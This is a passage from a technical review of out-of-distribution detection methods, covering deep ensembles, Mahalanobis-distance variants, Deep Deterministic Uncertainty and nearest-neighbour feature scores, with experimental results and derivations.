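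If this explanation is right, mutual information should do better on OOD images that make individual networks confident. ImageNet-O provides a test, because its creators selected images on which a trained ResNet was confident. Mutual information was the best score on ImageNet-O. This is only one dataset, and Xia and Bouganis present the link to individual networks' confidence as a hypothesis.

Among images with the same mean member entropy, they found nearly the same mutual information for ID and OOD images, apart from slightly higher values on textures. The limit that member entropy places on mutual information is the same for all these images, so it can't explain the result. Disagreement added little information beyond mean entropy. This is consistent with the table, where leaving disagreement out of the ensemble's entropy hardly changed the average results.

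Newer studies show that this finding does not hold for every ensemble. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) tested an ensemble that uses fewer resources alongside a deep ensemble, with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. It found that mutual information was the more informative score. For the deep ensemble, average mutual information was 3.2 times as high on OOD images as on ID images.

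Training can also encourage useful disagreement. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) attached several output heads to shared networks and trained them to agree on ordinary satellite images and disagree on other inputs. With one of the two network designs, this raised the AUROC of mutual information by 2.1 to 2.7 points over heads trained with ordinary cross-entropy. It also beat a five-network deep ensemble on all four OOD datasets. Disagreement can be a good score, but an operator should compare it with plain entropy before relying on it.

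### Why averaging helps anyway

If disagreement added so little on ImageNet, something else must explain the advantage of ensembles there. Xia and Bouganis propose that each network, together with its score, is a separate detector of OOD images, and that averaging the scores cancels some errors because the detectors make different mistakes. This suggests averaging whichever score works best on a single network, and mean energy did give the best results on average in their comparison.

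They support the idea with Jensen's inequality. If a linear formula turns each score into a probability of being OOD, the log loss of the averaged probability is never higher than the members' average log loss. However, the inequality does not guarantee that the average beats the best member, and a lower log loss does not guarantee a higher AUROC, so experiments are needed to tell whether averaging improves detection.

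Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured five DenseNet-121 networks separately before combining them. The networks had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, between 74.3% and 74.5%. Their FPR95 on iNaturalist ranged from 46.6% to 84.7% with RankFeat, a score computed after removing the strongest component of a network's features, but only from 55.7% to 61.0% with MSP.

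Combining four networks reduced the average FPR95 from 63.1% to 40.9% for RankFeat and from 58.4% to 53.4% for MSP. Fang and colleagues attribute RankFeat's larger gain to its use of features, which they think carry richer and more varied information than logits. This is compatible with the idea that averaging works by cancelling individual errors, since more varied features would lead to more varied mistakes.

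They also built ensembles by adding small random changes to the weights of one trained network. With the energy score, these copies helped less than independently trained networks, as one would expect if the copies made nearly the same mistakes.

Averaging does not help every score on every dataset. With Mahalanobis distance, which compares an input's features with Gaussians fitted to the training features, averaging over four networks reduced FPR95 on textures from 53.5% to 39.0% but left it at about 84% on photographs of places.

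### How many networks are enough

A simple model shows why the gains level off. Suppose that, among images of one kind, each network's score has variance σ² and the scores of any two networks have correlation r. The average of M scores then has variance

σ² (r + (1 − r)/M)

The σ²r part of the variance comes from errors the networks share, so adding networks doesn't reduce it. An ensemble of M networks removes 1 − 1/M of the rest, which is 50% for two networks, 80% for five and 90% for ten. If r is 0.8, ten networks reduce the total variance by only 18%.

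Measured gains follow a similar curve. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported a log loss of 0.959 for one network, 0.867 for two, 0.809 for five and 0.789 for ten. Two networks therefore gave 54% of the ten-network improvement and five gave 88%, close to the model's predictions of 56% and 89%. This match supports the general pattern but doesn't prove the model right, because log loss on ordinary images isn't the variance of an OOD score.

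OOD detection also improves less and less as networks are added. In the ImageNet experiments by Fang and colleagues, the average FPR95 of MSP on iNaturalist was 58.4% for one network, 54.7% for two and 53.4% for four.

Larger ensembles also gave more consistent results. On iNaturalist, the standard deviation of RankFeat's FPR95 fell from 14.0 points for single networks to 5.4 for ensembles of four. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because Fang and colleagues drew all the ensembles from the same five networks. Any two ensembles of four shared at least three networks, so their results were bound to be similar.

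Fang and colleagues compared an ensemble of three DenseNet-121 networks, with 24 million weights in total, with a single ResNet-50 of similar size (26 million weights). With MSP, the ensemble had a lower FPR95 on all four OOD datasets, for example 63.5% against 68.0% on textures. With GradNorm, a score based on gradients, the single ResNet-50 was generally better. Because DenseNet and ResNet are different architectures, the experiment does not isolate the effect of ensembling.

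### When the members barely disagree

Most evidence for deep ensembles comes from images. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) examined networks that process graphs, such as molecules or road maps. Each layer of these networks updates a node using information from its neighbours. They tested eight datasets, mainly with ensembles of five networks.

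The members gave nearly identical predictions, which the paper calls "epistemic collapse". An ensemble typically gave the correct answers less than 1% more probability than a single network did in classification, and about 5% more in regression, where the output is a number. Earlier studies of ensembles, mostly in computer vision, had found gains of around 20%. Much of the regression gain came from averaging the predicted values. On two of the three regression datasets examined in detail, the improvement was almost the same when one member's uncertainty estimate replaced the ensemble's.

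Disagreement didn't become much more useful under covariate shift either. Vieira and colleagues trained networks on sparsely connected parts of two graphs and tested them on densely connected parts. Prediction errors grew, but the ensembles' likelihood gain stayed below 3%. On a dataset of road traffic speeds, the ensemble had a log loss of 2.39, compared with 2.51 for a single network. Predicting the same bell curve for every input did better than both, with a log loss of 1.37.

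The networks had learned different weights, and averaging those weights generally produced a worse model than any single network. This suggests that training had reached different solutions with almost the same output.

Vieira and colleagues link this similarity to smoothness. They measure how much a set of predictions f varies across a graph by its Dirichlet energy, the sum of (fᵢ − fⱼ)² over all connected pairs of nodes. If every network fits the training labels exactly, the total variance between networks satisfies

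total variance ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ

where ρ is an upper limit on the networks' average energy, E_min is the lowest energy that any predictions fitting the labels can have, and λ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to labelled ones. The networks cannot differ at the labelled nodes. If their predictions also change little between neighbours, they have little room to differ elsewhere.

The bound does not prove that trained graph networks are always smooth. On one dataset where connected nodes tend to differ, the gain was larger, at roughly 14%, as the theory would suggest, but it varied widely between runs.

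This study measured likelihood and calibration (how well stated confidence matches accuracy), not the AUROC for detecting OOD inputs, which can be high even when disagreements are small because they can still rank inputs well. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of digit classifiers of different widths. Wider networks disagreed less on both digits and pictures of clothing, but the AUROC for separating the two rose slightly.

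In another experiment, Kirsch divided 24 CIFAR-10 networks into groups, averaged the predictions within each group and measured disagreement between the groups. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, their averages became more similar, as the averages of larger random samples do. Disagreement therefore shrank, and the AUROC on house numbers fell modestly. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave partly like such a group, but notes that other explanations are possible. An ensemble of larger models may therefore not give a stronger disagreement signal.

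### The cost, and a single-network alternative

An ensemble of M networks needs M times as much training, storage and computation per input as a single network. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* notes that running the networks in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Five ResNet-50 networks together have about 128 million weights. ODIN takes about three times the computation of MSP and needs no additional networks.

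Changing the score can often improve detection with less compute than training more networks. In Xia and Bouganis's experiments, MSP from one network had a mean FPR95 of 66.6%. Using five networks reduced it to 63.5%, while switching to energy on one network reduced it to 47.7% with almost no extra compute. It therefore makes sense to try a better score before training more networks.

The exception in their results was near-OOD photographs, which came from ImageNet classes similar to the training classes. On these, the entropy of one network had an AUROC of 78.2%, against 77.6% for the mean energy of five, so averaging did not make up for energy being poorly suited to these images. Entropy from five networks reached 79.7%.

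Unlike a post-hoc score, an ensemble also improves classification. The five networks together had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with an average of 19.0% individually. A system that already runs an ensemble for accuracy needs almost no extra computation to get the averaged OOD score.

Some methods share weights between members to save computing resources, but this can lose much of the ensemble's benefit. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested one such design on CIFAR-10 and found that a true deep ensemble had better accuracy, calibration and OOD detection. Another option, suggested by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, is to train one network to imitate the ensemble's average. That network's probabilities don't show how much the original networks disagreed, although the ImageNet results suggest that this loss may be small.

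A single network can also come close to an ensemble by using different information. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, combine a classifier with an estimate of how common an input's features are in the training data. For each class k, they compute

αₖ = prior + n · density(x) · pₖ(x)

where n is the number of training examples and pₖ is the classifier's probability for the class. The added term acts as a rough count of similar training examples with that label. When the density is low, the count is small and the final prediction moves towards equal probabilities for all classes.

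They compared this method with a five-network ensemble of the same design:

| ID data | OOD data | AUROC, five networks | AUROC, one network with density |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.7% | 90.0% |
| Spectra of galaxies and quasars | Spectra of stars | 74.3% | 67.9% |

The difference on house numbers is smaller than the variation between runs, so the two methods are tied. The ensemble's lead is small but consistent on CIFAR-100 and considerable on the star spectra. It was also slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10, at 96.1% against 95.0%. These results give little reason to use five networks for far-OOD images like the house numbers. The case for an ensemble is stronger when the unfamiliar inputs closely resemble the training data.

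Carlotti and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier with a constraint on how much each layer can stretch its inputs, so the single network isn't a purely post-hoc alternative. They estimated the density by fitting one Gaussian per class to the features, as in the earlier method Deep Deterministic Uncertainty. Removing the density lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 50.4%, about chance. Removing the classifier's probabilities instead left it at 90.0%, so the method's ability to detect these images came entirely from the Gaussians.

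## Gaussian densities on features: Mahalanobis distance and mixture models

A Gaussian density score compares an input's features with those of the training images. It models the features of each class as a Gaussian with a centre and a spread, and gives a high score to inputs far from every class. The most common version is the Mahalanobis distance, which needs only a trained classifier and one pass through its training data.

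### From class means to a score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the basic score as follows:

1. Run every training image through the classifier and average the feature vectors of each class c. The result is the class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from each feature vector the mean of its class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all these differences. It describes how much the features vary around their class means, and all classes share it.
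3. For a new image with features h, compute the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:

D²(h) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides by the variance in each direction. Suppose there are two features, with variances of 4 and 0.01. A step of length 1 from the class mean gives a squared distance of 1/4 = 0.25 along the wide direction and 1/0.01 = 100 along the narrow one. The Euclidean distance is 1 in both cases, but the first step is half a standard deviation, which is unremarkable, while the second is ten standard deviations, where almost no training image would lie.

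The score can therefore detect a small change in a feature that hardly varies among the training images. It also depends heavily on the smallest variances, which are the hardest to estimate.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussians by linking them to softmax. If each class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h is the same for every class and cancels when classes are compared. This leaves a linear function of h for each class, which is what a classifier's final layer computes. But a softmax classifier can also work well on features that are not Gaussian, so its success doesn't show that the features are Gaussian.

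As a check, they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean and got about the same accuracy as with softmax. This supports using class means and a shared covariance for classification, but it gives little evidence about how well the Gaussians fit the edges of each class, where an OOD score has to work.

With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as OOD, they reported these results:

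| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---:|---:|
| MSP | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 96.7% | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis, altered input | 98.3% | 7.7% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 98.4% | 8.6% |
| Mahalanobis, altered input and several layers | 99.1% | 3.6% |

The alteration works as in ODIN, except that it moves the image towards the nearest class mean. The basic distance beat MSP but not ODIN. The additions that put it ahead of ODIN have settings that Lee and colleagues tuned on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the OOD dataset itself.

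The settings can also be tuned on adversarial images, which are ID images altered to fool the classifier. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, this lowered the AUROC on house numbers from 98.4% to 84.4%, still above the 79.5% for MSP. Most later work uses only the basic distance on the last features, which has no settings to tune.

### The distance as a mixture density

The Mahalanobis distance is closely related to the density of a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of Gaussians:

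q(h) = Σ_c π_c N(h; μ_c, Σ_c)

With one component per class, π_c is the share of training images in class c. The OOD score is −log q(h).

If the classes share one covariance, the negative log-density of class c is half the squared Mahalanobis distance to its mean, plus a constant. If the classes are also equally common, the mixture score differs from ½D² plus that constant by at most log C for C classes, which is 6.9 for 1,000 classes. This difference is small compared with ½D² itself, which is around 500 for an ordinary image with 1,000 Gaussian features, so the two scores rank most inputs similarly.

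*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) uses the full mixture density and proves that this score performs as well as one based on the true density of the features, if the features follow the assumed Gaussians.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out that the Mahalanobis distance alone is not enough when each class has its own covariance. The negative log-density also includes ½ log det Σ_c, which grows with the spread of the class. Without this term, a very spread-out class would seem close to almost every input.

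Class labels make the mixture easy to fit, because they show which component each training image belongs to. Expectation-maximisation (EM) fits a mixture without that information. It starts from a guess at the components and repeats two steps:

1. For each training image, compute the probability that it came from each component.
2. Recompute every component's weight, mean and covariance, counting each image in proportion to those probabilities.

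Each round of EM raises the likelihood of the training data or leaves it unchanged. The components need not match the classes, so EM can split a varied class into several clusters. But the user has to choose the number of components, and the result can depend on the initial guess.

A mixture can also describe features when a task has no classes. *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (2023) fits a mixture to the features of traffic scenes and uses the negative log-likelihood as the score. *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) keeps one Gaussian per class with a shared covariance and trains another model to correct the density.

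### Estimating the covariance

A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images but only about 1,300 per class. If a class has fewer images than features, its estimated variance is zero in some directions, so its covariance matrix has no inverse. Using one covariance matrix for all classes avoids this by pooling their images.

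Even when the inverse exists, the smallest estimated variances tend to be too small. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are four examples per feature. A standard result on random matrices gives estimated variances from about 0.25 to 2.25 along the estimated covariance matrix's principal directions. In the direction with the smallest estimate, the score then overstates squared distances about fourfold, for ordinary images as well as unfamiliar ones. With all of ImageNet and 2,048 features, the range is only about 0.92 to 1.08, so this problem has little effect on a shared covariance.

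Shrinkage pulls the estimate towards a matrix with equal variance in all directions:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − λ)Σ + λvI

where v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and λ lies between 0 and 1. In the two-feature example, λ = 0.01 raises the small variance from 0.01 to 0.03, which cuts the squared distance of 100 to 33. The distance in the wide direction stays at 0.25. The Ledoit-Wolf method calculates λ from the training features, so it needs no OOD data. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) applies it to a network that locates objects in images.

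Shrinkage helps most when examples are scarce. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) tested it in systems that identify what a user is asking for, and found that it did especially well across several datasets when each class had five or ten examples.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is more drastic, because it keeps only the directions with the largest variance. This removes the least reliable estimates, but in the two-feature example it would also discard the direction in which the unusual input stood out.

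Outliers among the training features can distort the covariance matrix, and neither method fully solves this. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the matrix to counter the distortion. In four near-OOD tests with a ResNet-18, the adjustment raised the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 68.8% to 79.8%.

The training method also affects the Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the feature variance in each direction. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) found that LogitNorm, which rescales the logits during training to reduce overconfidence, left almost no feature variance in many directions.

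### Relative Mahalanobis distance and near-OOD inputs

Mahalanobis distance can score near-OOD inputs poorly even when the covariance is well estimated. The squared distance is a sum over independent directions, and if the features are Gaussian, each direction contributes 1 on average for an in-distribution input, whatever its variance. Directions in which in-distribution and OOD inputs look alike therefore add noise to the score.

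Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, tested a CIFAR-100 classifier with 640 features on CIFAR-10 images. These OOD images were clearly further away in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but not in the other 520. If the features are Gaussian, those 520 directions add random variation with a standard deviation of about 32 to the squared distance, and this can hide a moderate difference in the first 120.

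Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance:

relative distance = D² − D₀²

Here D₀² is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, ignoring class. In a direction where the class means coincide, the variance within classes equals the overall variance, so that direction's contributions to the two distances cancel. Where the class means differ, the overall variance is larger, so the subtraction removes less.

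On networks trained from scratch, the AUROCs were:

| ID data | OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | MSP |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| DNA sequences | DNA from new classes | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |

The relative distance improves on the ordinary distance by a wide margin in two of the tests, but it leads MSP by at most 2.5 points. In the DNA test, the ordinary distance's AUROC fell from 66.2% to 53.1% between two points in training, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative distance improved along with the accuracy and then levelled off.

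The relative distance gave mixed results on pretrained networks. With CLIP features and no further training, it raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 83.6% to 91.2%. But on a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, it lowered the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images from 94.4% to 93.1%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative features.

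The subtraction can also remove useful evidence. If the class means in the two-feature example differ only in the wide direction, the step along the narrow direction now scores 100 − 100 = 0, so the score may miss an input that is unusual in a way unrelated to the classes.

Results on ImageNet fit this concern. Müller and Hein (2025) compared the two scores on 44 classifiers in *Mahalanobis++*. The relative distance lowered the average FPR95 from 62.5% to 58.8% on near-OOD images but raised it by about one point on far-OOD images. Both changes were much larger for a ResNet-50, where FPR95 fell from 75.5% to 64.6% on near-OOD images but rose from 32.2% to 61.2% on far-OOD images.

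### Mahalanobis++: removing the length of the feature vector

Müller and Hein trace another failure to the length of the feature vectors. In a Gaussian with about 1,000 dimensions, nearly all vectors of a class have similar lengths, because the random variations in so many directions average out. But in many trained networks, the lengths vary widely within and between classes.

This matters because short vectors tend to get low distances. Using a SwinV2 transformer, Müller and Hein rescaled the features of OOD images but not those of ID images. Doubling the length of the feature vectors made the detector flag every OOD image at the usual threshold. Halving it, or setting all the features to zero, made the detector accept them all as ID.

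The Mahalanobis distance often fails to detect plain black or single-colour images, which often produce short feature vectors. The Gaussian model helps to explain why. With 1,000 Gaussian features, a vector's squared distance from its class mean is 1,000 on average, whereas a vector exactly at the mean scores zero. An input whose features vary unusually little can therefore score closer to the mean than a real training image.

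A similar effect might explain a result in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a study of electrical brain recordings. Mahalanobis distance beat the other classifier-based scores on three kinds of altered recording. But when a filter removed the slow waves, its AUROC fell to 25% in one test, meaning that it usually placed the altered recordings closer to the training data than the ordinary ones.

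Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length, h/‖h‖, before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. It has no settings and doesn't change the classifier. Müller and Hein found that it made the features closer to Gaussian and the variances of different classes more alike. Averaged over the 44 classifiers and five OOD datasets, the results were:

| Score | FPR95 |
|---|---:|
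| MSP | 52.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |

The average gain of 7.6 points includes one extreme case, a ResNet-50 trained by contrasting pairs of images, whose FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Without it, the average gain is about 6.6 points. Normalising helped 41 of the 44 classifiers.

Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with a particular mix of image alterations and regularisation. Their feature lengths were already stable, and normalising raised FPR95 from 21.0% to 23.9% for the larger one. The third was an ordinary ResNet-50, where normalising helped on near-OOD images but raised FPR95 on far-OOD images from 32.2% to 43.0%, apparently because the feature lengths carried useful information.

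Researchers disagree about what that information is. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* reports that OOD features tend to gather near the origin, and gives an example with CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD. Müller and Hein found that natural OOD photographs often had longer feature vectors than ImageNet images, while artificial noise had shorter ones. A rule that flags short vectors as OOD would therefore work on some shifts and fail on others.

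*MahaVar* (2026), a more recent extension, also measures how much an input's distances to the classes vary, since the smallest distance reflects only the nearest class.

### Feature collapse and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

No feature density can detect an unfamiliar image whose features match those of a training image, a problem known as feature collapse. A classifier only has to keep the information that separates its own classes, so it may discard whatever would distinguish a new object.

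Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, try to prevent it with a constraint on the network f:

K_L ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K_U ‖x − x′‖

The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops small changes in input from causing large jumps in the features. The DDU method encourages both properties with residual connections, which add a layer's input x to its output g(x), and spectral normalisation, which limits how much g stretches distances. If g multiplies distances by at most L, with L < 1, then the distance between two outputs of x + g(x) is at least 1 − L times the distance between their inputs, so distinct inputs stay distinct.

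In practice, this only encourages the network to keep different inputs apart. Mukhoti and colleagues set the limit to 3 in their experiments on digits, and the guarantee doesn't hold at that value. A network that continuously maps 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 features also can't keep all possible inputs apart.

After training, DDU fits one Gaussian per class, each with its own covariance, and uses the mixture density as the OOD score. It uses softmax entropy separately to recognise familiar but ambiguous inputs. In one test, the ID data included ambiguous digits and the OOD data were pictures of clothing. Entropy had an AUROC of about 83% because the ambiguous digits also had high entropy, while DDU's density reached 99.9%. Densities fitted to the features of VGG-16 and LeNet, which have no residual connections, reached 89.0% and 71.4%.

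On standard image datasets, Mukhoti and colleagues compared DDU with an ensemble of five networks. The AUROCs below come from a Wide ResNet, averaged over 25 runs:

| ID data | OOD data | One network, entropy | One network, DDU | Five networks, entropy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 94.4% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 91.3% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 88.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
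| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 77.4% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 81.5% | 83.1% | 83.0% |

DDU, which uses a single network, matched or beat the ensemble on four of the five pairs. The ensemble still classified more accurately, with 82.8% on CIFAR-100 against 81.0% for DDU.

How much spectral normalisation contributes to this gain depends on the dataset. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it raised the density's AUROC from 90.9% to 91.3%, so most of the gain came from using a density. For CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet, it raised the density's AUROC from 78.1%, which is worse than entropy, to 83.1%.

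Residual connections may matter more. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the protection against feature collapse to them. It also found that preserving more information can hurt performance. For example, a digit classifier made to encode colour performed worse on coloured digits.

Separate class covariances are a problem when there are many classes. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and the Wide ResNet has 640 features, so each covariance needs some correction before it can be inverted. On ImageNet, Müller and Hein tested mixtures of this kind on normalised features and got an average FPR95 of 56.3%, worse than MSP. Their test shows that a more flexible density can do much worse than a single shared covariance, but it does not isolate the effect of the covariances, because the classifiers had no special training against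 feature collapse.

### Which layer to read

Using earlier layers is another way to avoid feature collapse, because they retain more information about the image. Lee and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance at several depths of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. When the OOD images were photographs of scenes or came from Tiny ImageNet, early layers often separated them from CIFAR-10 images better than the last features did. Early layers respond to fine detail, so some of that advantage may come from resizing artefacts like those Zhang and colleagues later excluded from their benchmark.

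An early layer produces a grid of values for each channel, which is too many values to estimate a covariance reliably. Lee and colleagues averaged each grid to one number, which loses the position of any unusual detail. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) instead projects and normalises intermediate features, then reduces them further with PCA before fitting the Gaussians.

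The best network depth for detection depends on the shift. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) found that different unusual patterns in medical images were easiest to detect at different depths. Lee and colleagues took a weighted average over layers, but they learned the weights from OOD samples. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) shows that these weights change with the OOD dataset used to learn them, so they may not suit other shifts.

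Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend running several detectors at different depths, each with its own threshold, which they found worked better than using the last layer or a weighted combination. The thresholds then have to be stricter, because four detectors that each falsely flag 5% of ordinary images will together flag about 19% if their errors are independent.

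## Nearest-neighbour distance in feature space

A nearest-neighbour score is the distance in feature space from a new input to the closest stored training features. It assumes nothing about the shape of each class, whereas a Gaussian score depends on how well means and a covariance describe the training features. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) proposed the standard version, usually called KNN, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They argued for it partly on the grounds that the features of each class failed a statistical test for being Gaussian.

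### From stored features to a score

The method has five steps:

1. Run every training image through the classifier and store its feature vector h from the layer before the logits.
2. Divide each vector by its length, z = h/‖h‖, so that all of them lie on a sphere of radius 1.
3. Do the same for the new image, and compute the Euclidean distance from its vector to every stored one.
4. Sort these distances and take the k-th smallest, r_k. This is the OOD score.
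5. Flag the image if r_k is above a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

The threshold can be set without OOD images. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) set it from the distances between reference features, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 1%. On ID radar images, the actual rate was between 1.0% and 1.7%. Conformal methods turn the same distances into p-values.

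On the unit sphere, the distance between two vectors depends only on the angle θ between them:

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

A cosine of 0.9 (an angle of about 26°) corresponds to a distance of √0.2 = 0.447, and a cosine of 0.5 (60°) to a distance of 1. Some papers, such as *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), use the cosine distance to the k-th neighbour instead, which ranks inputs in the same order.

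### The distance as a density estimate

If k of the n training points lie within a distance r_k of an input, that neighbourhood contains a share k/n of the training data. Its volume in m dimensions is proportional to r_k to the power m. Dividing the share by the volume gives an estimate of the density:

density ≈ k / (c · n · r_kᵐ)

where c is a constant that depends only on m. In two dimensions, for example, if the distance to the k-th neighbour doubles, the estimated density falls to a quarter. Unit-length vectors lie on the surface of a sphere, which has one dimension fewer, so for them the exponent is m − 1.

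Since k and n are fixed, ranking inputs from largest to smallest r_k is the same as ranking them from lowest to highest estimated density. The density value itself is of little use in high dimensions because small changes in distance change it enormously. With 2,048 features, increasing the distance by 1% divides the estimated density by about 700 million.

Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on r_k gives the same decisions as an optimal classifier that uses this estimated density. The proof assumes that OOD inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense region of ID data. Near-OOD images tend to fall close to that region, so the proof gives little assurance about them.

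### What scaling to unit length removes

Scaling discards the length of the feature vector. On an ImageNet classifier, Sun and colleagues found that scaling lowered the average FPR95 by 61 points, to 38.5%. Without it, the detector accepted almost every OOD image.

Their explanation is that ID images had longer feature vectors than OOD images, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Suppose an ordinary image and its nearest training image both have vectors of length 10, with a cosine of 0.9 between them. The distance between them is 4.47. Now suppose an unfamiliar image has a vector of length 4 and its nearest training image has one of length 5, with a cosine of 0.6 between them. Their distance is 4.12, so the unfamiliar image is wrongly ranked as closer to the training data. After all vectors are scaled to length 1, the distances are 0.447 for the ordinary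 image and 0.894 for the unfamiliar one, which corrects the ranking.

Müller and Hein's results on natural photographs showed that this pattern does not hold everywhere. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark of networks that predict material properties, found that length alone had an average AUROC of 50%, no better than chance.

Papers also define KNN differently. *Catalyst* (2026) describes it as the mean distance to the k nearest features, with no scaling step, while *MOOD* takes the mean distance between scaled features. Using the mean instead of the k-th distance made little difference in the 2022 experiments, but leaving out the scaling can make a very large difference. KNN results from two papers may therefore not be comparable if only one scales the features.

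### Why distances still work in many dimensions

Distances tend to become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, an effect known as distance concentration. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues showed in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* that under broad conditions the distance to the nearest data point approaches the distance to the farthest. They observed the effect in as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

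In the simplest case, the dimensions are independent and a squared distance is a sum of m random terms, one per dimension. Its mean grows in proportion to m, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √m. With 100 times as many dimensions, the relative differences between squared distances are therefore about a tenth as large.

*How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2023) gives the example of 50,000 points spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1. To contain ten points on average, a smaller cube needs sides of only 0.014 in two dimensions but 0.9958 in 2,048 dimensions, where it covers almost the full range of every feature.

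Real data fill the space unevenly. Their intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to describe them, can be far lower than the number of values stored. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (*Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, 2019) estimated it at about 12 to 25 in the last hidden layers of ImageNet classifiers, which had 512 to 4,096 units. In 20 dimensions, the smaller cube would need sides of only 0.65.

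However, in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet images at only 26 to 43, despite their 150,528 pixel values. The two studies used different estimators, but the gap in intrinsic dimension between pixels and features seems too small to fully explain why features work better. The meaning of the distances also matters, because training groups features, but not pixels, roughly by class.

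In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show that estimates of intrinsic dimension are unreliable. They prove that in almost all common networks the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next, yet the estimates usually rise in the early layers. This is a limited problem for OOD detection because the estimators use the ratios between neighbour distances, so a low estimate still means that some neighbours are clearly closer than others, whatever the true dimension is.

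Concentrated distances can still separate ID from OOD inputs well. If ID images have k-th neighbour distances between 1.00 and 1.01 and OOD images have distances between 1.02 and 1.03, detection is perfect even though all the distances are nearly equal. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) similarly argues that neighbours can reflect the real structure of the data even when noise dominates the distances.

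Irrelevant features still add noise to the nearest-neighbour distance, as they do to the Mahalanobis distance. Ghosal and colleagues reduce this noise by training the classifier so that each class's logit uses only the features that contribute most to it. On CIFAR-100, this lowered KNN's average FPR95 from 47.2% to 31.3%. They found that keeping too few features also worsened detection, because it removed information needed to recognise OOD images. The method requires retraining, so it is not post-hoc.

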